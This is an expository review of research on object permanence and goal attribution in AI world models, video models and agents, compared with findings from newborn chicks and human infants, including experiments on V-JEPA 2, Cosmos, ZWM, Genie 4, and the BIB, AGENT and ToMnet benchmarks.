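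World models can leave out information that is in their input. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model built like Dreamer-v3 received observations containing a few slowly changing quantities and a large, irrelevant fluctuation. A linear formula could recover the quantities from the observations, but the trained model did not keep them in the latent state that the researchers probed. An agent might similarly stop representing a hidden ball if something else in the image took up the model's capacity.

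None of these experiments keeps an object hidden over time. *PhiJEPA* (2026) comes a little closer, using images of a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers covered part of an image, had a predictor fill in the missing description, and looked for the most similar uncovered image. The positions of the agent and block matched closely in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent without the predictor. But this tests how well a system can complete a single image, which does not require memory.

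### Two worlds that differ only out of view

Xie and Alanwar hid an object and measured, moment by moment, what information about it remained in the internal activity of V-JEPA 2, which is a video model and not an agent. They tested the model's two networks separately: the encoder, which describes video, and the predictor, which infers missing descriptions.

1. They make two versions of a short video in which a ball rolls across a patterned background. Halfway through, the ball carries on in one version and vanishes in the other. The versions are identical until then, and afterwards differ only within a strip along the ball's path.
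2. From that moment on, they withhold the strip from the model. What remains is the same in both versions.
3. The predictor infers a description of the missing strip, $\hat z$.
4. The encoder receives each complete video and produces the two true descriptions, $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$.
5. They check which of the two is closer to $\hat z$.

The comparison uses a signed distance:

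$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}.$$

Suppose the prediction is 50 units from the absent world and 48 from the present one, and the two worlds are 40 units apart. Then $e = (50 - 48)/40 = 0.05$, which is positive, so the prediction counts as "present". The researchers repeated the test in 60 scenes and reported the share that counted as present at each 0.27-second step.

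A model that forgot the ball would not score one half, because it would fill the strip with background, which looks more like the world without the ball. To find a baseline, the researchers ran the same test with no ball ever drawn. They also calculated the score of a model that only kept a copy of the last thing it saw.

In the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2, the share of scenes in which the ball was counted as present fell from 92 per cent just after it was hidden to 0 per cent at the next step, 0.27 seconds later. In scenes without a ball, the share was 30 per cent and then 0 per cent. The share fell from 58 to 0 per cent in the smallest version and from 98 to 17 per cent in the largest. The middle-sized model did better when the ball had stopped moving before it was hidden, averaging 41 per cent from half a second onwards, but a copy of the last view would have scored about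 97 per cent.

The encoder's descriptions contained information about whether a ball was present. A probe of these descriptions detected correctly every time whether a visible ball was there, even a tiny one. In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away with it. For the next three and a half seconds, a probe of the encoder's description of the closed box was 91 to 100 per cent accurate in detecting whether it contained a ball. However, when the box opened after half a second, the predictor's output was classified as containing a ball in only 5 per cent of scenes, or 2 per cent using the encoder's own probe.

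The encoder's success is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because the encoder processes a whole stretch of video at once, including the frames in which the ball was still visible. Unlike an agent, it does not have to carry the information forward in time.

How the researchers hid the ball also mattered. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90 per cent of each video missing, but in the main test only the strip was hidden. When Xie and Alanwar also withheld 90 per cent of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, although the other two still lost it almost at once. One possible explanation is that the predictor fills a gap from its surroundings at that instant and uses earlier frames only when those surroundings are not enough. Consistent with this, showing the ball again at the end of the video affected the model's prediction only for the step just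 before the ball came back.

### Teaching the predictor to keep the ball

The researchers then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on simple scenes in which balls entered boxes that later opened. Afterwards, it counted the ball as present in every test scene with a ball in the box, however long the box had been closed, and in none where the box had never held one. With real video backgrounds, it still counted the hidden ball as present in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes.

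This was partly due to practice, since the same program generated the training and test scenes. The new prediction was also too rigid. Even when the strip was visibly empty at the end, the model kept predicting a ball in most scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap.

The extra training raised the middle-sized model's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, which looks like evidence that it had learned object permanence. To check, the researchers trained other copies of the predictor, without the special practice on boxes, on three sets of scenes. Objects moved normally in the first set, nothing moved in the second, and every object jumped to a random place in every frame in the third. The table gives IntPhys accuracy under two scoring methods, one that always starts from two frames and one that uses the lowest surprise over several starting lengths.

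| Extra training | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Hidden moving ball still present after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Objects stay still | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

All three copies improved on IntPhys, but none could reliably keep track of a ball in a closed box. The copy that had never been shown motion did almost as well on IntPhys as the one trained on normal motion, yet it soon lost track of a moving ball. Even scenes in which no object persisted from one frame to the next raised the score, perhaps because they made the model more familiar with simulated images. A gain on IntPhys is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned object permanence.

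The last row is also a problem for the new test. The copy trained on jumping objects still counted a hidden moving ball as present in 95 per cent of scenes after half a second, although its training could not have taught it that objects persist. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, with scenes of this kind, their method cannot distinguish learned persistence from familiarity with the images or a tendency to copy.

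Training on natural video taught a model different parts of object permanence depending on which regions of the video the researchers hid. After they trained the smallest model for 16,000 more steps, hiding the same region throughout each video, it could keep track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but usually lost a stationary one. When they also hid some regions only from partway through, and mixed in some box scenes, the model never lost a stationary ball but tended to treat moving ones as if they had stopped where they were last visible.

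A further experiment used videos of real hands with a coin added to the palm. Once the hand closed, even the encoder retained little trace of the coin. A predictor trained on hands that did or didn't hold a coin learned a shortcut. It predicted a coin when the hand reopened if that hand had ever held one, even if the coin had been taken away first. Adding box scenes and examples of removed coins, and training the encoder as well, fixed this on eight new videos. The method also worked on most of four videos of people who had not appeared in training. But accuracy on IntPhys dropped to about 30 per cent, well below chance.

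### A ball that left the scene

Video generators need a different method of measurement. Xie and Alanwar tested a version of Cosmos that produces video as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each. They compared the probabilities it assigned to two continuations, one in which a box opened to reveal a ball and one in which the box was empty. Because balls are harder to predict than empty boxes, they subtracted the result for a control video.

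Cosmos seemed to remember a ball carried inside a moving box for a second when the control was a box that had never held a ball. The evidence was 20.1 nats, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In a second control, a ball rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. Against that control, the evidence was −2.7 nats, which is not distinguishable from zero. Seeing a ball earlier had apparently made Cosmos expect a ball somewhere, without linking it to the box.

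When the box stayed still, the evidence against the second control was 20.7 nats after one second and 18.7 after two, so Cosmos retained some information about where the ball was in this case. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, retained information about even the largest ball for only about 0.3 seconds.

### Steering a model's physics

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to change what VideoMAE treats as possible. A probe trained on 216 IntPhys videos distinguished possible from impossible ones with about 70 per cent accuracy at layer 5. Alam added multiples of the probe's direction to the activity at that layer. A moderate shift one way made the probe classify every video as impossible, and a shift the other way made it classify every video as possible.

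However, the same probe supplied the direction and judged the result. If $f$ is the average activity and the probe's score is $w\cdot f + b$, adding $\alpha$ times the unit direction $w/\lVert w\rVert$ changes the score to

$$w\cdot f + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert.$$

The score rises by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ whatever $w$ represents, so the score of a probe trained on random labels would have been just as easy to raise. Pushes after layer 5 could not have changed the score, because it was measured at layer 5. Alam reports that these later pushes had no effect, and takes this to mean that the model's physics is located at layer 5 and earlier. The test would be more informative if it measured how pushes change what VideoMAE predicts in the missing parts of a video.

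Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, measured the predictions of three kinds of network, which they trained to forecast the paths of two objects from the objects' positions and velocities instead of images. They then looked for directions in the networks' internal activity associated with contact and with object permanence, and removed each in turn.

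Removing the permanence direction increased the error in predictions about hidden objects in all nine trained networks, by an average of 0.0071. But removing a matched random direction increased it by about 0.0085, so this is not good evidence that the networks used the permanence direction in particular. The contact direction passed the same check, since removing it increased the error in predicting collisions by 0.0032, compared with about 0.0014 for a random direction.

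### Where the readings disagree

Different ways of reading V-JEPA 2's predictor lead to opposite conclusions about whether it still represents a hidden ball. By the nearest-world test, the ball disappears from the predictions almost at once, and the encoder's probe gives the same result. But when Xie and Alanwar trained a new probe on the predictor's own output, it could distinguish scenes with a hidden ball from scenes without one 99 to 100 per cent of the time. They also placed each prediction on a scale from 0 for the world without the ball to 1 for the world with it. Half a second after a moving ball was hidden, the prediction scored 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there was no ball. A copy of the last view would have scored 0.87.

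So the predictor keeps a trace of the ball, but the trace is too weak or in the wrong form to make its output resemble a scene with a ball in it. Whether this counts as keeping the object depends on the system that uses the predictor. A planner that compared predictions with the encoder's descriptions would treat the ball as gone, though a network trained to use the trace might still detect the ball.

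Probes of video generators leave a similar gap. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that generators contain physical information that does not appear in the videos they make. Its probes tested for a general difference between possible and impossible events, whereas the test of Cosmos was for one ball in one box, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

The results also seem to conflict over whether predicting pixels helps. The SimCore agent, which generated future images, stored the most about its room, while VideoMAE, which also generates images, stopped representing a ball almost as soon as it was hidden. This may be because the two predict from different information. SimCore had to generate later views from its latent state and the agent's actions, so it benefited from storing information about things no longer in view. VideoMAE fills gaps in a video and can often rely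 on the parts around them.

The missing experiment for agents is to edit the internal state that encodes a hidden object's location and test whether the agent's behaviour changes. Researchers could return to the Animal-AI grid, where a sphere falls into one of several holes, and train a probe on Dreamer-v3's latent state to identify the hole. If the probe succeeded, they could replace the part of the latent state it relies on with the same part from an episode in which the sphere fell into a different hole. An agent that used this information should head for the new hole, and a random edit of the same size should not send it there. If the agent did not change course, it might have recorded where the sphere went without learning to act on that information.

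## What kind of training produces an object concept

Reading an agent's internal activity can show that it tracks a hidden sphere, but not which part of its training taught it to. To find that out, researchers have to control what the learner sees. They can't do this with human infants, who have usually spent months watching things disappear and come back before anyone tests them. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newly hatched animals, points out that the findings on infants could therefore reflect either learned or unlearned knowledge. A chick can walk on its first day, so a laboratory can hatch it in the dark, choose everything it sees, and test it within a week.

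### Chicks that had never seen one thing hide another

A newly hatched chick imprints on the first conspicuous object it sees, becoming attached to it and following it. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) made such an object disappear and then gave chicks a choice of two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could have hidden the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object. The Animal-AI task in which only one wall is big enough to hide a sphere uses the same idea.

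Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of experiment in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. Eight chicks each lived alone for four days in a chamber with a monitor at either end. The monitors showed a red object moving around a virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it. Even the food was loose grain in a transparent trough, because a heap of grain doesn't behave like an object.

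From the fifth day, a chick could start a trial by walking up to the object. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor. In the easier version, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder version, one screen slid across to cover the object and slid back, taking the object with it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded where the chick stood. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier version, and seven did so in the harder one. The preference weakened in the second minute. Each chick completed 1,351 trials on average, so the results for individual birds are unlikely to be due to chance.

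A chick could pass the easier version by going to where it last saw the object. In the harder version, it last saw the object in the middle of the room, so going there wouldn't work, but it could still pass by following the moving screen. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, chicks find it harder to predict where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was rolling before it disappeared.

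### When hidden objects jump

In their second experiment, Wood and colleagues raised eight more chicks in worlds where the object repeatedly moved behind one of two screens. After up to 20 seconds, both screens sank into the floor. For four chicks, the object was always where it had disappeared, while for the other four it was always behind the opposite screen, as though it had teleported. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events.

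In the test, the screens stayed up. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind. The chicks raised in the unnatural world had seen thousands of violations and no normal events. If they had learned that world's rule and acted on it, they would have waited by the opposite screen. With only four chicks in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of the rearing.

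### Built in, or learned from what stayed visible

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists later evidence, which fits the core knowledge hypothesis.

An earlier study from the same laboratory complicates that conclusion. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) also found that chicks developed object permanence without ever seeing one object hide another, but chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place did not develop it. In the unnatural world of the 2024 study, the object moved smoothly whenever it was visible and jumped only while out of view. The chicks may therefore have learned from the smooth visible motion that objects stay on connected paths, and the hidden jumps may not have disrupted that learning.

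Prasad and colleagues favour learning as the explanation, but their result doesn't prove it. A built-in ability might need normal experience to survive, and seeing objects jump might damage it. Chicks raised with such jumps also become worse at recognising objects, which could make them worse at searching for one. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that chicks need to see things move smoothly but don't need to see them being hidden, whether seeing smooth motion creates the expectation or only preserves it.

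Some of the learning could also happen in the egg. Before a chick hatches, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina. Each wave resembles an object in that it is a connected patch moving along a continuous path. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained neural networks on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves. The networks learned to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. Their early layers became sensitive to edges, and their later layers began to group objects by shape, whereas untrained networks had grouped them by colour. So a general learning process can acquire some of the structure of a newborn visual system without any images of the world. This is far from object permanence, which the researchers did not test.

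In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that no learning may be involved. He proposes that a region of the brainstem keeps a running estimate, for each direction, of how likely it is that something worth approaching is there. The estimate moves with whatever the animal sees moving. When an object goes behind a screen, the estimate for that direction stays high for a while, so the chick goes there. Byrnes calls this explanation a hunch. If he is right, the chicks' behaviour is weaker evidence of an object concept than it seems, because this routine could work without representing the object's shape or colour, or even that it is an object.

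On any of these accounts, a chick seeing the world for the first time already has something that an agent with random parameters lacks. V-JEPA 2 has been trained on far more smooth motion than any chick has seen, yet in the tests by Xie and Alanwar its predictions usually stopped tracking a moving ball almost as soon as the ball was hidden. Wood and colleagues suggest giving artificial systems a "prenatal" phase of training on simulated retinal waves, followed by a period in which some of what they have learned becomes fixed.

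### Simulated chicks

The same laboratory also put learning agents in virtual copies of its chambers. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues copied an experiment in which chicks spent a week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. They trained 312 agents with PPO, each for a million steps. The agents saw through a camera and could move and turn. Their only reward came from one of three "curiosity" algorithms, which give more reward for views that are unusual or hard to predict. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested the agents as they had tested the chicks.

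Given a choice between the familiar object and a blank wall, the chicks spent 88 per cent of their time by the object and the agents 59 per cent. Every chick had imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the agents had. The researchers then showed the familiar object from new angles, alongside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. Eighty-seven per cent of the chicks recognised the familiar object, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object because it often looked more like the images they had trained on.

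The gap may partly reflect the choice of reward. Imprinting is an attachment to something familiar, so a reward for novelty is an odd way to produce it. Pak and colleagues also note that similar visual networks have learned to recognise objects from new angles in the same chambers, so the images contained enough information. In a March 2026 talk, Samantha Wood, a member of the laboratory, argued that general-purpose networks can develop perceptual and cognitive abilities when coupled with suitably structured bodies.

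The 2023 study tested recognition, not object permanence, but training agents in the unnatural world could show how they form expectations about hidden objects. An agent rewarded for being near the object when the screens dropped would probably learn to wait by the opposite screen, because nothing in PPO favours continuous paths over teleportation. If so, its expectations about hidden objects would be realistic only to the extent that its training world was.

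### Learning from a child's own video

A system that learns from real video doesn't have that problem, but it may need a lot of video. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used 868 hours from cameras worn by 34 children between about five months and five years old, or roughly three months of waking life. It also trained a version on 132 hours from one child, or about 13 waking days.

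The Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) learns from pairs of images taken less than half a second apart. It receives the whole first image and a random tenth of the second, in small patches, and has to predict the rest of the second. To do this well, it has to combine what things look like in the first image with how the patches show they have moved.

ZWM answers questions "zero-shot", without labelled examples, by comparing two of its predictions instead of using a probe. For example, it can find the outline of a cup on a table as follows.

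1. The researchers give the model an image of the cup and ask it to predict the next image.
2. They ask again, but this time they include one small patch of the cup, shifted slightly to the right.
3. The model predicts an image in which the rim and handle have shifted too, while the table has stayed where it was.
4. The researchers calculate how each point has moved between the two predictions. The points that moved with the patch make up the cup.

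The model trained on children's video found objects in this way about as well as some systems trained on large sets of human-labelled images, though the best of those systems did slightly better.

Aw and colleagues tested the model's intuitive physics with short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects. The scenes covered whether an object holds together, what happens when the hand moves the upper or lower of two stacked objects, and whether a push passes from one object to another. The model received the starting image and the hand's final position. It was right nearly every time in almost all categories, and the version trained on one child's video did about as well. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100 per cent after its usual training, but a version trained on the children's video did not, so the learning method matters as well as the training data.

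The test was lenient, since it counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting image was. It also didn't cover object permanence. ZWM compares two moments and has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't track an object that has been out of sight for several seconds. Aw and colleagues name longer memory and object permanence as next steps. Their results are evidence against the idea that a learner needs built-in knowledge of how objects hold together and push one another, but don't show whether it needs built-in knowledge that hidden objects persist.

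The model's object concept also depends partly on a rule the researchers chose, which treats whatever moves with a patch as part of the same object. They accept that this rule is a small built-in scaffold and suggest that evolution may have given infants something similar. The model's physics score reached 80 per cent of its eventual gain after 9 per cent of the training, while its ability to outline objects took 70 per cent of the training to reach the same point. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a system can predict the results of a push before it can reliably outline an object.

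The choice of what to hide during training made a large difference. When the researchers hid equal shares of both images instead of nearly all of the second, the model did substantially worse. Xie and Alanwar similarly found that V-JEPA 2 learned to keep track of either moving or stationary balls, depending on which parts of the video were hidden.

### A million and a half lessons in permanence

Designers can train for object permanence directly instead of hoping it will emerge from ordinary video. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang and colleagues describe 150 small programs that each generate 10,000 versions of an animated scene. Ninety cover permanence, with balls rolling through tunnels, screens sliding across rows of objects, and boxes changing places with things inside them. The other 60 cover solidity. The model sees the first half of each five-second clip and has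 to generate the second half. The researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 on all 1.5 million samples.

In one test scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one. After the turntable makes a half-turn, the ball should be under the cup at the back. The trained model lifted that cup and revealed the ball. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball there.

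Twenty people compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made each one. The researchers converted 361 of these judgements into Elo ratings. The trained model came third with 1,680, behind two commercial systems tied at 1,724. Among models that continue an existing video, as this one does, the next best scored 1,457, so the trained model would be expected to win about 78 per cent of direct comparisons with it. The trained model ranked between first and third on the three kinds of permanence scene, but fifth on barriers and eighth on collisions.

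These rankings don't show how much the training helped, because the exam did not include the same model without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in design, so the training may not explain the whole lead.

The results also don't show that the model learned a general principle. The 300 test questions come from the same 150 programs as the training data, so every test scene is a new version of one the model has trained on about 10,000 times. A model could pass by learning 150 kinds of ending. The researchers say that they vary the number and paths of the objects, but they also say that the random seed changes only colours, materials and lighting. If the second description applies, some questions may be nearly the same as training clips except in appearance.

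Researchers could test transfer by training a model only on scenes without containers and then testing it on cups and boxes. In the Physion study, models trained on seven scenarios did only slightly worse on an eighth, so some transfer is plausible. But Xie and Alanwar's experiment with coins in hands shows that this kind of training can easily teach a shortcut. Every clip also comes with a written description, so the model's performance is weak evidence of what an agent could learn without language.

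### Stored worlds and generated worlds

Designers can now train an agent in two kinds of simulator. One is a game engine, like the one behind Animal-AI, which stores every object. The other is a generative model like Google DeepMind's Genie 4, introduced in October 2026, which generates a scene from a description or picture and produces each new image in response to the user's actions.

Objects in a generated world may not last. Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026) reports that Google acknowledges object permanence and visual details can drift during longer sessions, while the user moves around, or after complex edits. Viewers of the demonstration videos noticed a castle tower change from square to round, and a motorcyclist gain a helmet although Google's written prompt had specified that he wore none. These observations don't establish how often drift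 happens.

Neither Google's demonstrations nor the Animal-AI studies compare agents trained in both kinds of world, so what an agent would learn from each can only be inferred. Object permanence holds in a stored world, so an agent that expects hidden objects to persist will be right. But the Dreamer-v3 agents' failures with hidden spheres suggest that training in such a world isn't enough to teach that expectation.

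An agent trained in a drifting world, where objects can vanish while out of view, could learn something false about reality. Suppose a sphere has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each second out of view. Its chance of still being there after $t$ seconds is $0.9^t$, which is 0.59 after 5 seconds and 0.28 after 12. If finding the sphere earns a reward of 1 and walking round the wall incurs a penalty of 0.3, the agent should search after 5 seconds but give up after 12. Its model of the training world would be accurate, but in a real building it might give up just as quickly on a person behind a wall.

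Drift might also replace things instead of removing them. One Genie 4 demonstration shows a crowded railway platform, and Popular AI points out that generating another plausible commuter is no substitute for keeping the original one. An agent trained in a world that made such replacements could learn to expect someone on the platform without learning to expect the same person.

Generated worlds could still be useful for training, because they can offer far more variety than hand-built arenas and may be consistent enough over a few seconds to teach short-term object permanence. Designers could use generated worlds for variety and a game engine for tasks in which objects stay hidden longer. They could also use the engine to measure how much disappearing objects teach agents to give up searching. They would delete hidden objects at a known rate during training, then check how soon the agents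 stop searching in a world where nothing disappears.

The source of the reward may matter as much as the drift. With Genie 4, Google uses a separate model to check from the images whether each step of a plan is complete. A reward from such a model would have the same weakness as any other reward based on camera images. Designers can avoid that weakness by basing the reward on a game engine's stored state.

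## Telling agents from things, and persons from agents

An agent might track hidden objects perfectly and still model a woman behind a wall the way it models a ball. It would expect her to have a position and a shape, and to stay put until something moved her. To help her, it would need to represent that she pursues goals and that things can go well or badly for her. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how infants come to recognise goals, and AI researchers have copied their tests.

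### From a reaching hand to moving shapes

In a study by Amanda Woodward (1998), infants aged five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball instead of right for a bear. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to keep pursuing the ball, even though that required a new movement. Woodward did not find this pattern when a rod or a mechanical claw did the reaching. Other researchers found that infants attribute a preference even to a box if it seems to move by itself.

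*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this research into a test for machines. Its short animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In each episode, an agent behaves consistently in eight videos, then does something expected or unexpected in a final video.

Suppose a purple square starts between a red disc on its left and a blue star on its right, and goes to the disc eight times. The disc and the star then swap places. A network predicts each sideways step as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual steps. The surprise score for a video is the largest error at any step.

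| What the network has learned | Predicted step | Error if the square goes right, to the disc | Error if it goes left, to the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square prefers the disc | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The square goes left | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing about this square | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a network that has learned the preference finds the trip to the star more surprising.

BIB provides 28,000 practice episodes, which separately introduce the elements that the test combines. In some, an agent travels a long way to a single object. In others, it chooses between two objects right beside it.

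Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next image. One of the first two ignored the order of events in the earlier videos. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed BIB videos to 11-month-old infants over Zoom. The table shows the infants' results from the larger of two experiments, which had 58 infants, alongside the networks' accuracy on pairs of videos, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

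| What the test is about | Infants | Moves, order ignored | Moves, in order | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue objects, not places | Looked longer at the unexpected event | 26% | 48% | 48% |
| A preference belongs to a particular agent | No reliable difference | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| Agents take efficient paths | Looked longer at the unexpected event | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Agents use a tool only when they need it | No reliable difference | 67% | 78% | 80% |

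The network that scored 26 per cent had learned which location the agent went to rather than which object. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The scores on tools are also less impressive than they look, because the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to its goal. They did well when nothing blocked the way, but scored only 47 to 63 per cent when the agent had to fetch a key to get past a barrier.

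The infants' results are weaker than they appear in the comparison. Their preference for the unexpected event in the test of goals was only just significant (p = 0.049), although a smaller experiment had also found it (p = 0.040). The infants showed no reliable difference on four of the six tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the key was too unfamiliar for the infants to understand what it did, so the tool task may not have tested their grasp of goals.

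In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold report that a video transformer matches the infants more closely than the earlier networks did, though their analysis of its errors was less encouraging. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) that found neural networks still limited in attributing goals.

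### A planner against a network

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses three-dimensional animations in which a cone, cube or sphere has to get past walls, ramps and gaps. It tests preferences, efficient paths and two harder inferences. One is that if an agent jumps while a screen hides it, there is probably an obstacle behind the screen. The other is that an agent values an object more if it works harder to reach it.

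Suppose climbing a low, medium or high wall takes an agent 1, 3 or 5 units of effort. The agent climbs a medium wall for a red ball but gives up at a high one, so the ball must be worth between 3 and 5 units to it. It climbs a low wall for a blue cube but gives up at a medium one, so the cube is worth between 1 and 3. An observer who has never seen the agent choose between the two can conclude that it will choose the ball when both are equally easy to reach.

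Shu and colleagues built BIPaCK, a system that reasons in this way. It considers many possible combinations of rewards and costs, uses a physics engine to plan the best path for each, and gives more weight to those whose paths resemble what the agent did. Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted path and the observed path. The researchers compared it with ToMnet-G, a neural network that learns to predict paths without built-in planning.

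| Training | One adult | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| One kind of trial left out, then tested | – | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out, then tested | – | 71% | 94% |

ToMnet-G is weaker than its 90 per cent score suggests. It got every preference test right when a harder obstacle stood in front of the object the agent liked less, because it had learned that agents avoid the harder obstacle. When both objects were equally easy to reach, before and during the test, it was right only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for BIPaCK. When its training left out agents that walk through walls, it nearly always rated such agents as less surprising than agents that took a possible route.

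BIPaCK's results show that assuming agents plan is a good way to predict their actions, but not that a system can learn this assumption. The designers supplied it, along with the physics and the idea that goals are objects. Gandhi and colleagues thought it would be difficult to extend this approach to BIB, but *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied a related one.

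Neither benchmark really tests whether a system can tell agents from things. In the main experiments on AGENT, both systems received labels that marked each item as an agent, an object or an obstacle. In BIB, the agent is the shape that travels around by itself. Neither benchmark has an equivalent of Woodward's rod. A better test would show two shapes following the same path, one that starts moving by itself and one that starts moving when something hits it. If a wall then appeared in the way, a system with a concept of agenthood should expect only the self-moving shape to go round it.

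### An observer trained on other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network, ToMnet, to model other artificial agents from observations of their behavior. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean representing the beliefs, desires and intentions of others. ToMnet, on which ToMnet-G is based, works in three steps.

1. It turns an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that describes the agent's character.
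2. It turns what the agent has done so far in the current maze into a similar list, intended to describe its present state of mind.
3. It uses both lists and a map of the maze to predict the agent's next move, the squares it will visit and the object it will end up taking.

In one experiment, each maze contained four coloured objects, and each agent had its own preferences among them. Some agents also received a large penalty for moving. After watching an agent go a long way to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. After watching an agent take the nearest object, ToMnet generally predicted that the agent would take a nearby object again.

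ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally leaves an object in one place and someone moves it while she is away. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in the old place. In the maze version, an agent saw its favourite blue object but had to step on a star before going back for it. As it reached the star, the objects sometimes changed places. The agent could see only a five-by-five window of squares around it, so it missed changes further away and headed back to where the blue object had been. ToMnet was given the whole maze, including the change, but still predicted that the agent would turn back. When the change happened within the agent's view, ToMnet predicted that the agent would not turn back.

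The original network made similar predictions even when no objects had changed places in its training episodes. According to a replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a related network succeeded mainly because of patterns in its training data, about 10 per cent of which showed false-belief situations. Rabinowitz and colleagues' result counts against that explanation for the original network.

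ToMnet could also have made these predictions without a concept of belief, by learning that agents react to changes near them and otherwise return to places they have passed. The agents could see through walls, so distance alone determined whether they saw an object, and the limit was two squares in each direction. The reaction ToMnet predicted weakened gradually with distance, with no sharp boundary at that limit. Researchers could separate distance from sight by using agents that cannot see through walls and moving an object that is near the agent but behind a wall.

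Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict what an agent believed about each object's location. But ToMnet learned this from belief reports the agents had been trained to give. An agent that only watches and acts would have no such reports to learn from.

### Representing a goal or predicting a movement

An observer that represents an agent's goal should still predict the agent's behavior correctly when the route to the goal changes. By this standard, ToMnet represents goals in mazes like those it trained on. When the researchers limited its description of an agent's character to two numbers, the descriptions clustered by the object each agent preferred, although ToMnet was never given the agents' rewards.

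The same method also picks up habits that have nothing to do with goals. ToMnet's descriptions of agents without memory fell into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one for agents that followed walls on the left and one for agents that followed walls on the right. ToMnet predicted anticlockwise exploration when given the average description of one group and clockwise exploration when given that of the other, so the descriptions do affect its predictions. But ToMnet represents both a preference for blue and a habit of keeping to the left wall as numbers that help predict movement, and nothing requires it to treat the preference as a purpose.

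Gandhi and colleagues point out that the original ToMnet experiments drew training and test episodes from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract the network's knowledge was. Results on BIB and AGENT suggest that this matters. The networks tested on them had designs based on ToMnet's, and they often failed to track an agent's goal when the test differed from their training.

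Giving the observer more structure helps it identify an agent's goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares a model organised around beliefs, desires and intentions with three others. After seeing half of a new agent's path, the structured model identified the goal 36 per cent of the time, and the others 26 to 29 per cent. After nine-tenths of the path, it reached 60 per cent, and the others 45 to 51 per cent. It did as well on new agents as on familiar ones, so it had learned more than the habits of particular individuals.

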